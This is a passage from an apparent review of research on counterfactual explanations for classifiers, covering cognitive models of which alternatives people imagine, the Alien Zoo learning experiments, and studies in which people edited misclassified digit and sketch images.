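Rehder and colleagues also tested a new model. In it, a person starts from the inferred background causes and changes them at random, one step at a time, gradually moving towards what is likely in general. If the person stops early, the alternatives stay fairly close to what happened. This model fitted about as well as Lucas and Kemp's. So people may favour close alternatives because they stop searching early, not because they value closeness itself. If so, giving people more time might weaken the preference, but the experiment didn't test this.

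In *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*, Navarre, Quillien and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2013 experiment in which 320 people answered three questions about a device with connected parts. For all three, people had to suppose that one part had been in a different state. They were more likely to conclude that the part's cause would also have been different if they answered the question about the cause first rather than last. Lucas and Kemp's model can't explain this, because it treats each question separately.

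Navarre and colleagues added the assumption that people often treat their earlier answers as facts about the imagined situation. The model then fitted much better, with an estimated 66% chance that people do this with each earlier answer. But the best-fitting value of s also rose from 0.29 to almost 1.

Across these studies, estimates of s range from 0.09 to almost 1, depending on the task, the cause and the rest of the model. The evidence for some sort of compromise is fairly good, but it doesn't provide a weight that a programmer could put into an algorithm.

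### What people can judge without prior knowledge

None of these experiments tested explanations of software, so applying the model to such explanations is an inference. Someone who has no idea which cases are common has a flat prior, meaning that every possible state seems equally likely to them. The second term in Lucas and Kemp's formula is then the same for every state, so only closeness can favour one alternative over another.

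Suppose three independent causes are all off, and s is 0.5. In one alternative, only the first cause is on. In another, only the second and third are on. With a flat prior, each cause stays off with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and switches on with probability 0.25. The first alternative has probability 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.141, and the second has probability 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.047. Each additional change divides the probability by three, whichever cause it affects.

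Now suppose the person knows that the first cause is on only 5% of the time, while the other two are each on 90% of the time. The alternative with one change now has a probability of 0.025 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.008, and the one with two changes has a probability of 0.975 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.197. The more distant alternative is about 26 times as probable because it better matches what usually happens.

This argument needs an adjustment for quantities such as income. If a person either keeps an income or redraws it from a flat prior, every changed income is equally probable, whether the change is one euro or ten thousand. Quillien and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a continuous background factor as the combined effect of many small processes, each either on or off. A small change in the total then usually requires changing fewer processes than a large one, so the alternatives can again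 be ranked by closeness.

If people judge explanations this way, a newcomer who knows nothing about a bank's customers should find the closest counterfactual the most believable. A loan officer who has seen thousands of applications should be more willing to believe a counterfactual that is farther away but describes a typical borrower. A density constraint would then suit the officer better than the newcomer, as long as the officer's experience resembles the bank's data. Participants in Kuhl and colleagues' experiment were probably in the newcomer's position, at least at the start, because the experiment used imaginary aliens.

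Few loan applicants are complete newcomers, since most people have some idea of what others earn. Their prior is also separate from their belief about the bank's rule, since an applicant who thinks that only income counts may still know which incomes and savings are common.

The model also measures closeness differently from most algorithms, because it compares background causes instead of input features. Suppose the applicant in the loan example recently lost a second job, and would otherwise have had an income of 36 and savings of 5. These figures are 2.5 times as far from the factual input as the closest counterfactual is. But only one background cause, the loss of the job, has to change to reach them. It is hard to think of a single event that would have raised her income by exactly 1,200 euros and her savings by exactly 2,400 euros, as the closest counterfactual requires. She might well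 find the more distant alternative easier to believe.

### Goals and other omissions

Lucas and Kemp point out that people often imagine alternatives in order to decide what to do. A student who fails an exam may think about what she would have needed to do to pass. If she normally prepares well and the exams are normally hard, the model predicts that she will mostly imagine having prepared better, which is useful to her. But if she never prepares much and the exams are normally easy, the model favours the alternative in which this exam was easier too, which she can't control.

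Lucas and Kemp could represent story readers' preference for changing what a character can control by giving each cause its own value of s, but they admit that explaining the preference would probably require ideas from outside their model. They also note that small changes in wording can matter, since people who suppose that a component "failed" tend to leave its causes alone, whereas those who suppose it "had not operated" are more likely to change them.

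The model has no term for how good or bad an alternative would be, either. Morales-Torres and colleagues cite a theory that the first possibilities people think of tend to be both likely and valuable. The berry experiment couldn't have revealed an effect of value, because participants had no reason to care how much the animal ate. A rejected applicant cares a great deal about getting the loan, and may therefore find some alternatives easier to believe or more painful to consider.

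Finally, the model leaves out the purpose of an explanation. The applicant may readily believe that keeping her second job would have got her the loan, but the job would have raised both her income and her savings, so she can't tell which of them mattered.

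## An experiment in which the closest counterfactuals taught people more

Kuhl and colleagues put people in the newcomer's position by asking them to learn how to feed imaginary aliens. To help them learn, the researchers gave them either the closest counterfactuals or computationally plausible ones.

### The Alien Zoo

The experiment was an online game called the Alien Zoo. Each player started with a pack of 10 aliens and had five kinds of plant to feed them. In each of 12 rounds, the player chose up to six leaves of each plant, and a decision tree turned this choice into a growth factor between 0 and 2. The program then multiplied the size of the pack by that factor, but never let it fall below two.

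Players had to work out the rule behind the growth factor. The factor rose steadily with the amount of plant 2, but only if the player also chose one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 made no difference.

After every second round, players saw their last two choices, what had happened to the pack, and, for each choice, a counterfactual selection of leaves that would have given a better result. One group (the closest group) saw the closest counterfactuals. For the other (the records group), the program could choose only from records in the tree's training data, which served as the set P.

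Kuhl and colleagues expected the records group to learn more, because seeing cases that represent the training data might help people picture that data accurately. They predicted that this group would grow larger packs, choose faster, be better at naming the plants that mattered and find its counterfactuals more useful. They didn't expect the groups to differ in how well they understood the feedback, since both saw it in the same format.

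In November 2021 the researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned 50 to each group. Each participant earned four dollars, and the ten best players earned two more. The researchers then excluded 26 people under rules they had set in advance. Twelve had given only positive or only negative answers in the survey after the game, and the others had rushed, failed attention checks or kept choosing the same plants without improving.

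This left 40 people in the closest group, after 10 exclusions, and 34 in the records group, after 16. The difference in exclusions could easily be chance, but some exclusions depended on how people behaved after seeing the counterfactuals, so the remaining groups may not be fully comparable. If the excluded people were mostly poor players, removing more of them from the records group would have raised that group's average and reduced the closest group's measured advantage.

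### What the players learned

The closest group ended the game with larger packs. The gap between the groups changed significantly over the 12 rounds (p = .017), and the closest group was ahead in rounds 11 and 12 in follow-up tests. This interaction between group and round accounted for about 3% of the variation left after setting aside the other effects (partial eta squared = .029). Average pack size over the whole game did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .112). Both groups chose faster after the first round, with no significant difference between them.

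The survey asked players which plants had been relevant and which irrelevant, and how they felt about the feedback. The table gives the average number of correct answers about the five plants (guessing would average 2.5), then the average ratings on a five-point scale.

| Survey question | Closest group | Records group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant plants | 2.85 | 3.21 | .255 |
| Irrelevant plants | 3.13 | 3.18 | .643 |
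| Feedback helped me increase the pack | 3.70 | 3.64 | .968 |
| I could use the feedback | 3.78 | 3.61 | .513 |
| Feedback would be useful to others | 3.75 | 3.65 | .631 |
| I understood the feedback | 3.98 | 4.12 | .200 |
| I found inconsistencies | 2.68 | 2.85 | .480 |

None of these differences is significant, so they aren't good evidence that the records group knew more, even though it did better than guessing on both questions about plants and the closest group did so only for irrelevant plants. But these results make "learned more" a slightly odd description of the closest group, whose members became better at feeding the aliens without becoming any better at naming the plants that mattered.

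### How solid the late advantage is

The preprint gives t = 4.040 and p = .012 for round 11, and t = 2.530 and p < .001 for round 12. With the same degrees of freedom, a larger t value should have a smaller p value, so the two t values are almost certainly swapped. With 472 degrees of freedom, t = 2.530 gives p = .012. The effect sizes, 0.693 standard deviations for round 11 and 1.101 for round 12, are also in almost exactly the same proportion as 2.530 and 4.040.

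Kuhl and colleagues write that they corrected all their follow-up tests for multiple comparisons, but with the t values in the right order, the p value of .012 for round 11 turns out to be uncorrected. Correcting it for 12 rounds gives about .14, so the lead in that round would no longer be significant, though the lead in round 12 still would be.

A bigger concern is that packs multiply. With a steady growth factor of 1.8, 10 aliens become 58 in three rounds and 189 in five, so finding a good diet two rounds earlier more than triples the final pack. A group's average can therefore depend heavily on a few successful players. The researchers later dropped multiplication for this reason in a companion study, *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), where packs instead gain or lose up to 10 aliens per round.

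The statistical model makes the problem worse, because it assumes that the random variation in pack size is equally large in every round. When packs multiply, the variation is probably much larger at the end of the game. The model would then make late differences look more certain than they are. Analysing each player's growth factor in each round, or the logarithm of the pack size, would avoid most of this. The data are public, so this would be easy.

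The rule, as the preprint describes it, also seems to have let players get the best possible result by choosing six leaves of every plant. That diet satisfies the condition on plant 5 and includes as much of plant 2 as the game allowed. In the companion study, the growth rate no longer rises with the sixth leaf of plant 2, to stop people from succeeding by choosing the maximum. If a few people in the closest group tried six of everything early, they could have raised its average considerably without learning anything from the counterfactuals. This would also explain how people could do well without knowing which plants mattered.

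The result may still be right, but the evidence comes mainly from one round of one game, and the analysis gives a lot of weight to the best players. Kuhl and colleagues call the effect relatively small and say it needs confirmation in larger studies. In the companion study, they summarise the finding more modestly, saying that newcomers did not benefit from the plausibility constraint. The data support that summary better than they support the claim that the constraint did harm.

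### A constraint without typical cases

The full dataset for the original game had 3,276,800 records, 100 copies of every possible case. That works out to 32,768 combinations of leaves, or eight possible amounts of each plant, one more than players could choose. A restriction to this dataset would have excluded nothing, because it contained every choice a player could make. To make the two conditions differ, the researchers trained the tree on a sample of only 10,922 records, about one in 300.

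If they drew this sample uniformly, chance alone determined which combinations ended up in it. The probability that all 100 copies of a given combination were left out of the sample is (299/300)¹⁰⁰, or about 72%, so the records group could have seen about 28% of the combinations. These were computationally plausible in the sense that they belonged to the training data, but they would have been no more probable than the rest, because the underlying distribution was flat.

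A bank's records are different because real incomes and savings cluster, so an approved customer on record is some evidence of what approved customers are usually like. The constraint was expected to help by showing people representative cases, but the experiment drew diets uniformly, so there were no typical alien diets to learn about. The experiment mostly tested what happens when a program randomly discards 72% of the possible counterfactuals, so it is weak evidence about density constraints such as Artelt and Hammer's.

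To see what the discarding might have done, suppose a player chooses 3, 4, 1, 5 and 3 leaves of plants 1 to 5, and the tree follows the rule exactly. There are too many leaves of plant 4 and too few of plant 5, so plant 2 has no effect. The closest counterfactual adds one leaf of plant 5. The resulting combination has a 28% chance of being in the sample. If it is, both groups would see the same counterfactual.

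Otherwise, the program must look at combinations that are two leaves away. Eight of these satisfy the rule without reducing plant 2, and the sample has a 93% chance of including at least one of them. The records group would therefore usually see a counterfactual that was at most one leaf further away than the closest one. But six of the eight include a change that has no effect, such as an extra leaf of plant 1. A player who saw one of these could not tell which of the two changes mattered.

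In this example, the constraint makes the counterfactual only slightly less similar to the player's choice, but often much less informative. A program that looked for a larger improvement would have fewer suitable records, so the real differences may have been bigger. Kuhl and colleagues write that the records group saw larger changes, but they don't report in the main text how much larger.

### The argument from similarity

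Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the closest group did better because it found its counterfactuals more psychologically plausible. They argue that players new to the alien world don't know which diets are common, so restricting the counterfactuals to training data can't make them seem more probable. If people instead judge plausibility by similarity to what happened, as De Brigard and colleagues' experiments suggest, they should find the closest counterfactuals more plausible.

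The first step is reasonable, and it agrees with what Lucas and Kemp's model implies for people with a flat prior. But it fits the start of the game better than the end. The gap appeared at round 11, when players had already made ten choices and seen up to ten counterfactuals, so they were no longer complete newcomers. The timing isn't decisive, though, since multiplication can hide an early difference in skill until much later.

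The next step has no direct evidence, because nobody asked the players how plausible the counterfactuals seemed. The ratings the researchers did collect don't favour the argument. If one group had found its counterfactuals noticeably easier to believe, it might also have rated them more helpful or easier to use, but it didn't. This is weak evidence, because people can believe an explanation without finding it helpful.

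It is also unclear why players would have found any counterfactual in this game hard to believe. A loan applicant may doubt that she could have had twice her savings, because savings take years to build up, but a player who chose three leaves could have chosen six with a few more clicks. Kuhl and colleagues similarly note, in discussing the game's limits, that every change was feasible and that changing one plant had no effect on the others. Players may have doubted that a suggested diet would have worked, but psychological plausibility concerns whether they could have chosen differently, not how the aliens respond to food.

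Even if the closest counterfactuals were more believable, they wouldn't necessarily teach people more. The loan applicant would readily believe an explanation that seemed to confirm her false belief about income. To support the argument, an experiment would have to measure both plausibility and learning, and show that people learn more from counterfactuals they find more plausible than from less plausible ones containing the same information.

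### Other possible reasons

Kuhl and colleagues mention two other explanations. The first is that a close counterfactual may make players feel they only just missed a better result, like Kahneman and Tversky's traveller who was five minutes late for a flight. That feeling is unpleasant and could motivate people to try harder. But the stakes were low, and the researchers suggest in later work that people may not have felt much regret about feeding imaginary aliens badly. If players in the closest group had tried harder, they might also have taken longer over their choices, but there was no sign that they did.

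The second possible explanation is mental load. A counterfactual that changes four plants is harder to compare with one's own choice than one that changes a single plant, and players had to make this comparison for two choices at a time. The two groups reported similar understanding of the feedback, which counts slightly against this explanation. But players may well have understood what a screen showed without working out what it implied about the rule.

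A third possibility is that the closest counterfactuals contained more usable information about the decision boundary. A scientist who wants to know what a plant does will change that plant and keep everything else the same. The closest counterfactual often does something similar, because unnecessary changes would add distance. In the example above, the player learns that a fourth leaf of plant 5 makes a difference. If a training record also changes plant 1, the player can't separate the effects of the two plants.

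The closest group was no better at naming the relevant plants, which makes this explanation less convincing, but the rule may explain why. There were two ways to make plant 2 effective, and a player needed only one of them. Once a player settled on four leaves of plant 5, plant 4 made no difference, so the closest counterfactuals should mostly have just added leaves of plant 2. The player could do very well without ever finding out that plant 4 can matter.

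The survey measure is also crude. In the simpler of the companion study's two experiments, all the players who saw counterfactuals identified plant 2 as relevant, compared with 57% of those who saw none. Yet the groups had similar overall scores for relevant plants, at 3.18 and 3.00. Each plant counts equally toward the score, although knowing about plant 2 helps players more in the game than knowing about plant 1.

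Players may also have improved by copying. Someone who enters each suggested diet in the next round can gradually build a larger pack without understanding the rule. Copying could explain the difference between the groups only if it worked better with the closest counterfactuals, for example because they led to higher growth factors. Kuhl and colleagues' main text doesn't compare how well copying would have worked with the diets shown to each group.

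A better experiment could separate the effects of similarity and information. One group could see counterfactuals that change a single plant by three leaves, and another could see ones that change three plants by one leaf each. Both kinds would be equally far from the player's choice if distance is the total number of leaves changed, but the first would make it much clearer which plant mattered. If the groups learned equally well, that would count against the information explanation. The same experiment could test the similarity argument by asking players to rate how believable each counterfactual seemed.

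### A missing comparison

The original experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the training records helped people less than the closest counterfactuals or didn't help them at all. The companion study partly fills this gap by comparing counterfactuals with a plain summary of past choices. Its two experiments had 45 people each, of whom 39 and 43 remained after exclusions.

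In the first experiment, plant 2 helped only if players chose one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four leaves of plant 5. None of the 19 players without counterfactuals had more than the minimum of two aliens by the last round, while the average pack grew among players with counterfactuals. In the second experiment, only the condition on plant 4 applied. Some players improved without counterfactuals, but those with counterfactuals were significantly ahead from round 5 onwards. The partial eta squared for the interaction between group and round was .153 in the first experiment and .444 in the second, compared with .029 in the original experiment. The rules and scoring differed, so this comparison is rough, but getting a counterfactual at all seems to have mattered much more than which kind people got.

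It's hard to say how people without explanations would have done in the original game. A player who chose leaves at random would satisfy its condition 59% of the time, because either plant could satisfy it, compared with 12% and 29% in the companion experiments. So players of the original game could probably have learned quite a lot by trial and error, which may be part of why both groups' packs grew.

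In the companion study, players with counterfactuals rated their feedback as much more helpful than players without them did (3.70 versus 1.79 in the first experiment, and 4.68 versus 3.71 in the second). The survey can therefore detect large differences in how people experience feedback. It found no difference between the two kinds of counterfactual in the original experiment, which suggests that they did not feel very different to players, although it could have missed a small difference.

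### Later versions of the game

Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, adapted the game to compare two methods that let players limit which changes the program may suggest. Players looked after a single alien, which was either healthy or not. One method, UFCE, searches for counterfactuals that change one, two or three features, and the researchers showed players the counterfactual nearest to their input. The other, DiCE, balances keeping counterfactuals close to the input against making them different from each other.

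Of 101 participants, 70 completed the experiment successfully, including 24 who received no explanations. The UFCE group performed better than the DiCE group, was more satisfied, and relied more on the suggestions. This fits the idea that people learn well from counterfactuals that make a few small changes. But UFCE and DiCE differ in several other ways, and neither group's counterfactuals were limited to training records, so the study doesn't repeat the original comparison.

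*For Better or Worse* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) provides a more informative test of the similarity argument, although its experiment was designed to compare counterfactuals that describe a better result with ones that describe a worse result. The researchers recruited 161 people and analysed the game data of 158, in four groups. One group saw how its choices could have turned out better, another how they could have turned out worse, a third saw one counterfactual of each kind, and the last saw none. The program computed both kinds the same way, by looking for a small change to the player's choice that would slightly raise or lower the predicted growth rate.

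Players who saw better alternatives outperformed those without counterfactuals from round 4 onwards. Players who saw worse alternatives did so from round 7, and players who saw both did so from round 8. Players who saw only worse alternatives did not do significantly better than players who saw none. They also identified fewer plants correctly than those who saw better alternatives, averaging 5.2 out of 10 compared with 6.6.

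The worse alternatives didn't help players, even though they were also minimal changes that a player could just as easily have chosen, so similarity to the player's own choice isn't enough to make a counterfactual useful. Kuhl and colleagues explain the difference by "regulatory fit", the idea that an explanation works better when it matches what the person is trying to do. Players wanted to increase their packs, and a better alternative shows them something to try next, while a worse one only rules out one option among many.

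Similarity could still matter among counterfactuals that point in the right direction. The 2023 experiment didn't vary it, and the failure to find a benefit from worse alternatives doesn't prove there is none. But the result makes it less likely that believability was the main reason for the closest group's success, since what players could do with a counterfactual clearly made a large difference. The ratings also support this conclusion. All four groups rated their feedback similarly, and the group without counterfactuals rated it highest by a tiny margin, so how people felt about an explanation was a poor guide to how much it helped them.

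## Counterfactual images drawn by people

In the Alien Zoo, players had to make sense of counterfactuals that a program had chosen. Delaney and colleagues instead asked people to create counterfactuals by editing images that a neural network had mislabelled. They gave the same images to four algorithms and compared the results. People made larger edits than most of the algorithms did, and their edits tended to turn the image into a clearer example of its correct class.

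### The editing task

The network recognised handwritten digits with 98.93% accuracy, which left 107 mislabelled images in the test set. The researchers picked 50 of these at random and had 42 computer science students edit every one. The students read, for example, that an image showed a 5 but the program had labelled it a 3. They could draw or erase on an enlarged version, which the software then shrank back to 28 × 28 pixels.

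Half of the students had to edit the image "to help the program correctly label the image". The other half had the same task but had to make "the smallest possible changes needed".

In a pilot study, five more students edited 30 sketches from a network that classified quick drawings of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas. The pilot used only the instruction without the extra condition.

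Two of the four algorithms are Min-Edit, Delaney and colleagues' name for Wachter and colleagues' method, and VLK, their name for Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method. The third, CEM-PN, looks for small changes but uses an autoencoder to keep the result close to the data. The fourth, REVISE, searches among an autoencoder's codes. Each algorithm produced one counterfactual per image, but people had produced 42 for each digit and five for each sketch, so the researchers averaged people's versions of each image pixel by pixel and scored the average.

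### Larger edits than most algorithms make

Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK all changed the digit images significantly less than people did, measured by both summed changes (L1) and straight-line distance (L2). REVISE changed them more than people did by L1 and about as much by L2.

The two measures can disagree because L2 gives extra weight to big changes in single pixels. If a pen stroke turns 20 pixels from 0 to 1, the L1 distance is 20 and the L2 distance is 4.5. If a program instead raises 80 pixels by 0.3 each, the L1 distance rises to 24 but the L2 distance falls to 2.7. We would expect REVISE's results if it spread its changes over more pixels than people did.

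Averaging people's drawings can't have exaggerated the size of their edits, and probably understated it. For example, if two people each add a 10-pixel stroke in different places, each edit has an L2 distance of 3.2, but their average has 20 half-bright pixels and an L2 distance of 2.2.

Students told to make the smallest possible changes made significantly smaller edits by both measures than students who were not (p < .001), but their edits were still larger than the algorithms' (presumably excluding REVISE). The sketches showed the same general pattern, though REVISE often failed to find a counterfactual for them.

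The published test for L1 on the digits, F(4, 45) = 331.81, seems to be based on 50 scores, although five sets of 50 images make 250. The differences are probably too large for this discrepancy to matter. The tests also compare images rather than people, which is a more important limitation. They are good evidence that the result would hold for other mislabelled images, but the sketch results still depend on the drawing habits of five students.

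### Closer to the correct class

The next table shows how well the images represent their correct class, with the score for digits first and sketches second in each cell. Confidence is the average probability the network assigns to the correct class under Monte Carlo dropout, and spread is how much that probability varies. Substitutability measures how useful the images are for training another classifier.

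| Score | People | Min-Edit | CEM-PN | VLK | REVISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (higher is better) | 0.94 / 0.71 | 0.62 / 0.34 | 0.59 / 0.19 | 0.66 / 0.31 | 0.33 / 0.16 |
| Spread (lower is better) | 0.11 / 0.15 | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.33 / 0.13 | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.23 / 0.03 |
| IM1 (lower is better) | 0.98 / 1.02 | 1.01 / 1.06 | 1.00 / 1.10 | 1.01 / 1.03 | 1.04 / 0.99 |
| Local outlier score (higher is better) | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.32 / 0.12 |
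| Substitutability (higher is better) | 50.05 / 55.98 | 42.72 / 41.29 | 43.17 / 41.46 | 49.25 / 45.85 | 45.76 / 49.42 |

The network classifies people's images with by far the highest confidence. This is partly because people made bigger edits, while a program that stops just past the decision boundary produces images that the network classifies with low confidence. Edit size doesn't fully explain the difference, because REVISE changed the digits about as much as people did, but the network gave its images an average probability of only 0.33 of belonging to the correct class.

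The other scores are less one-sided. REVISE and VLK beat people on the local outlier score, and REVISE has the best IM1 for sketches. REVISE also has the lowest spread for sketches, but this only means that the network consistently gave REVISE's images a low probability of being correct.

People's images scored only slightly higher than VLK's on substitutability for digits. The score is a percentage of the accuracy of a classifier trained on 50 real prototypes, which labelled 75.57% of the test digits correctly. People's images therefore gave an accuracy of about 37.8%, compared with 37.2% for VLK and 32.3% for Min-Edit. So people's images were more typical than most of the algorithms' images, but much less useful as examples than real prototypes.

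The best evidence for prototypes comes from Grad-Cos, which measures similarity by how images would change the network during training. By this measure, people's images were closer to prototypes of the correct class than any algorithm's, for both digits and sketches. For example, when the network misclassified a helicopter and an unfinished pizza as mushrooms, people drew rotor blades on the helicopter and filled in the missing parts of the pizza. The algorithms mostly altered a few pixels, with no visible effect.

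VLK did not do the same, even though its loss has a term that pulls the image towards a prototype. This prototype is the average code of the five images in the desired class nearest to the original, so the term pulls towards the nearest part of the class rather than its centre. Other terms in the loss also penalise large changes.

Averaging the drawings could have improved people's scores. If 42 people tidy up the same 5, the average loses the quirks of each drawing and may look more typical than any of them. The drawings are public, so each could be scored separately to show how much this matters.

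### What the edits say about similarity

Delaney and colleagues see their results as evidence against the assumption that a plausible counterfactual differs as little as possible from the original. They say that psychologists don't usually equate plausibility with similarity, and instead tend to propose something closer to consistency with prior knowledge. This fairly describes Connell and Keane's work, but the experiments by Stanley and colleagues and by De Brigard and colleagues are important exceptions.

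The edits fit norm theory quite well. Digits that a very accurate network mislabels usually look odd, and the students replaced the odd features with normal ones, which Kahneman and Tversky call a downhill change. The students also added pixels more often than they erased them. Delaney and colleagues connect this with the psychologist Ruth Byrne's observation that people tend to create counterfactuals by adding something new.

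The students knew much more about what they were judging than the participants in Kuhl and colleagues' experiment did, so the two results don't really conflict. The students had seen countless 5s and knew what one should look like, whereas nobody has seen a typical alien diet. Like the experienced loan officer, the students could find more distant alternatives plausible under Lucas and Kemp's model. For such familiar classes, a prototype computed from the data is also probably close to what people expect, so we can't tell from the drawing experiment whether the prototype or the students' expectations guided the edits.

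Delaney and colleagues' conclusion is also more favourable to similarity than their main result. They write that people do compute minimal differences, but "in a semantic space, rather than a pixel space". On this view, adding rotor blades is a small change because it adds one part to the object, however many pixels it takes. This is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it. Grad-Cos measured how close the edited images were to prototypes, not how much they differed from the originals, and it used a measure of similarity derived from the network instead of people's judgements.

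A mislabelled image is also an unusual starting point. The student already saw the image as a 5, so the edit only made a messy 5 clear, which may look like a very small change. By contrast, a counterfactual for a refused loan applicant has to turn a refused case into an approved one. Asking people to turn a correctly labelled 3 into a 5 would be closer to the loan case.

### Distance in pixels and distance to the eye

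Pixel distance can be a poor measure of how different two images look to people. If a 1 is drawn as a vertical line 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, moving it one pixel to the right turns off 20 pixels and turns on 20 others. The L1 distance is 40, but hardly anyone would notice the change. Adding a six-pixel bar at the top turns the 1 into a 7, and the L1 distance is only 6.

So the students' edits could look small even when they were large in pixels. In a study in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), 20 users judged whether the changes in counterfactual photographs were subtle and meaningful, and whether the resulting image was realistic. Comparing their judgments with the distances in the table gives only a rough idea of how the measured size of a change relates to how large it looks, because the distances come from a separate evaluation of the same three methods. LPIPS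 measures the difference between two images by the features a trained network extracts from them.

| Method | L1 distance | LPIPS | Subtle | Meaningful | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse counterfactuals | 5,139 | 0.20 | 50.6% | 48.4% | 24.6% |
| Diffusion counterfactuals | 12,799 | 0.35 | 45.0% | 62.0% | 34.7% |
| Blended Diffusion | 35,678 | 0.58 | 31.0% | 38.7% | 52.2% |

Larger changes looked a little less subtle to users. The diffusion method changed the pixels about two and a half times as much as the sparse method, but users called its changes subtle only slightly less often and found them meaningful more often.

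The method that stayed closest to the original produced the fewest realistic images. This does not mean that bigger changes are more believable, because users judged an image's realism whether or not it showed the intended class. Blended Diffusion sometimes produced a picture that looked nothing like the original. Such a picture can be realistic and still be useless for explaining how the original could have been different.

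LPIPS is the most popular attempt to get closer to human perception. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) attributes its wide adoption to earlier work that found it strongly resembles how people perceive similarity. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which explains the decisions of deepfake detectors, objects that LPIPS changes little after a small but decisive edit and a lot after a large but irrelevant one. Liedeker and colleagues also mention research on reconstructed images in which standard similarity measures poorly matched people's judgements of recognisability.

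Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, argue that the choice of distance measure determines whether the search finds a meaningful change or an adversarial one. They add that adversarial examples can lie within the data distribution, so requiring a counterfactual to resemble the data doesn't rule them out. They criticize REVISE for assuming that pixel distance is a good measure of similarity and that small steps between codes change the image smoothly, neither of which is true for complex images.

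Their own method measures distance with a robust network, meaning one that its developers trained to resist adversarial changes. The program starts with a path of images from the original to some real example of the desired class. It then adjusts the images in between to minimise

E = ½ Σᵢ Σₖ (wₖ/δt) ‖hₖ(xᵢ₊₁) − hₖ(xᵢ)‖²

where xᵢ is the i-th image on the path, hₖ is the response of the robust network's k-th chosen layer, wₖ stops large layers from dominating, and δt is the step length. Squaring favours even steps. Covering a distance of 4 as 2 + 2 costs 4 + 4 = 8, whereas 1 + 3 costs 1 + 9 = 10. Finally, the program lets the end of the path move. It repeatedly looks for the point nearest the original that the classifier already puts in the desired class, and continues from there.

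This method still searches for a close counterfactual, but it defines closeness differently. Its definition is probably nearer to what Delaney and colleagues mean by a semantic space than anything they tested. The evidence linking it to human perception comes from earlier findings about robust networks, so someone would still have to check it against people's judgements of these particular images.

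Some changes in counterfactual images are too small to help people understand a classifier. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) describes a study in which people used such images to work out which features mattered to a classifier. The images slightly altered the background, which was irrelevant. A neural network could measure this change, but twenty-nine participants didn't see it and nine others thought it too subtle to matter. Some who noticed it wrongly concluded that the background was relevant. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) accordingly recommends changes that people can notice and understand, ideally with only one altered concept per image.

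### Why people may have drawn more than they needed to

The students had to help the program, which is a different task from imagining how the image could have been different. If you want to help someone read your handwriting, you write more clearly rather than look for the smallest stroke that might change how they read it. Delaney and colleagues themselves later proposed an analysis based on "explanation goals" to account for the difference between people and algorithms.

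An earlier experiment by Cai and colleagues, which Delaney and colleagues describe, also suggests that people dealing with a misrecognised drawing care about what the correct class looks like. In the experiment, 1,150 people drew common objects for a program to identify. When the program got a drawing of an avocado wrong, for example, it could show either drawings of other avocados or drawings of similar objects such as pears. Only the drawings of the same object improved people's understanding of the system.

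The students also apparently got no feedback on whether their edits had worked. An algorithm can test thousands of candidates and stop as soon as the label changes, but a student had to guess where the decision boundary was. A loan applicant who doesn't know the bank's rule but has to name figures the bank will definitely approve would sensibly go well beyond (31.2, 4.4). Even with the instruction to make the smallest possible changes, a careful person will leave a margin.

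The drawing tool also limited the students, because a pen and an eraser can't brighten hundreds of pixels by 2% each, which is the kind of change that often fools a network. Even a student who knew exactly how the network worked could not have copied Min-Edit very closely. Telling students after each stroke whether the label had changed, and asking them to stop once it had, would show how much of the gap comes from not knowing where the label changes.

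Finally, making an explanation is different from judging one. The students drew what they thought would help, but nobody asked them or anyone else how believable the images were. A person might draw a perfect 5 and still find a slightly altered one easier to believe as a way the original could have looked. The results are good evidence about which counterfactuals people make for this purpose, but only indirect evidence about psychological plausibility.

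### Later studies of images

Researchers have not reached a consensus on the conclusion Delaney and colleagues drew. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) still says that a counterfactual's quality depends on how similar it is to the original image. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) calls for changes that are plausible "from a human perspective", but interprets this technically as lying within the data distribution and not being an outlier. Under that interpretation, REVISE's digits would be more plausible than the ones people drew, as measured by the local outlier score.

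Delaney and colleagues' study still seems unusual in having people make the counterfactual images. Most later studies have people judge or learn from images that a program made, so they don't directly confirm or contradict the main finding of Delaney and colleagues.

*Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) found that close counterfactuals helped novices learn to distinguish two types of simulated black hole. The program tried edits of ten strengths and kept the weakest one that changed the label. One group of 10 people studied unpaired examples for three minutes, and another group of 10 watched videos of images turning into these counterfactuals. On a test of 50 images, the first group averaged 78% and the second averaged 90%.

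This result agrees with Kuhl and colleagues' finding that people can learn well from small changes, although here the program selected its edits by LPIPS rather than pixel distance. But the groups were tiny, and a video draws attention to what is changing, which could explain part of the improvement. The result also doesn't contradict Delaney and colleagues, because someone learning to tell two classes apart needs to see exactly what separates them, while someone helping a program recognise a 5 has a good reason to make the whole digit clearer.

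Expert judgements of medical images show that an image can look plausible without clearly conveying the intended difference. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) tested edited and generated images meant for training other models, not for explaining them. Ultrasound images meant to show differences in body mass index scored 4.00 out of 5 for plausibility, but the intended difference was identified in only 52.9% of the 34 pairs assessed. Images meant to show how far an artery had narrowed scored lower, at 3.47, yet an expert sorted them into four grades of severity with 65.3% accuracy. The tasks differed, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but the less plausible images seem to have conveyed more of the intended information.

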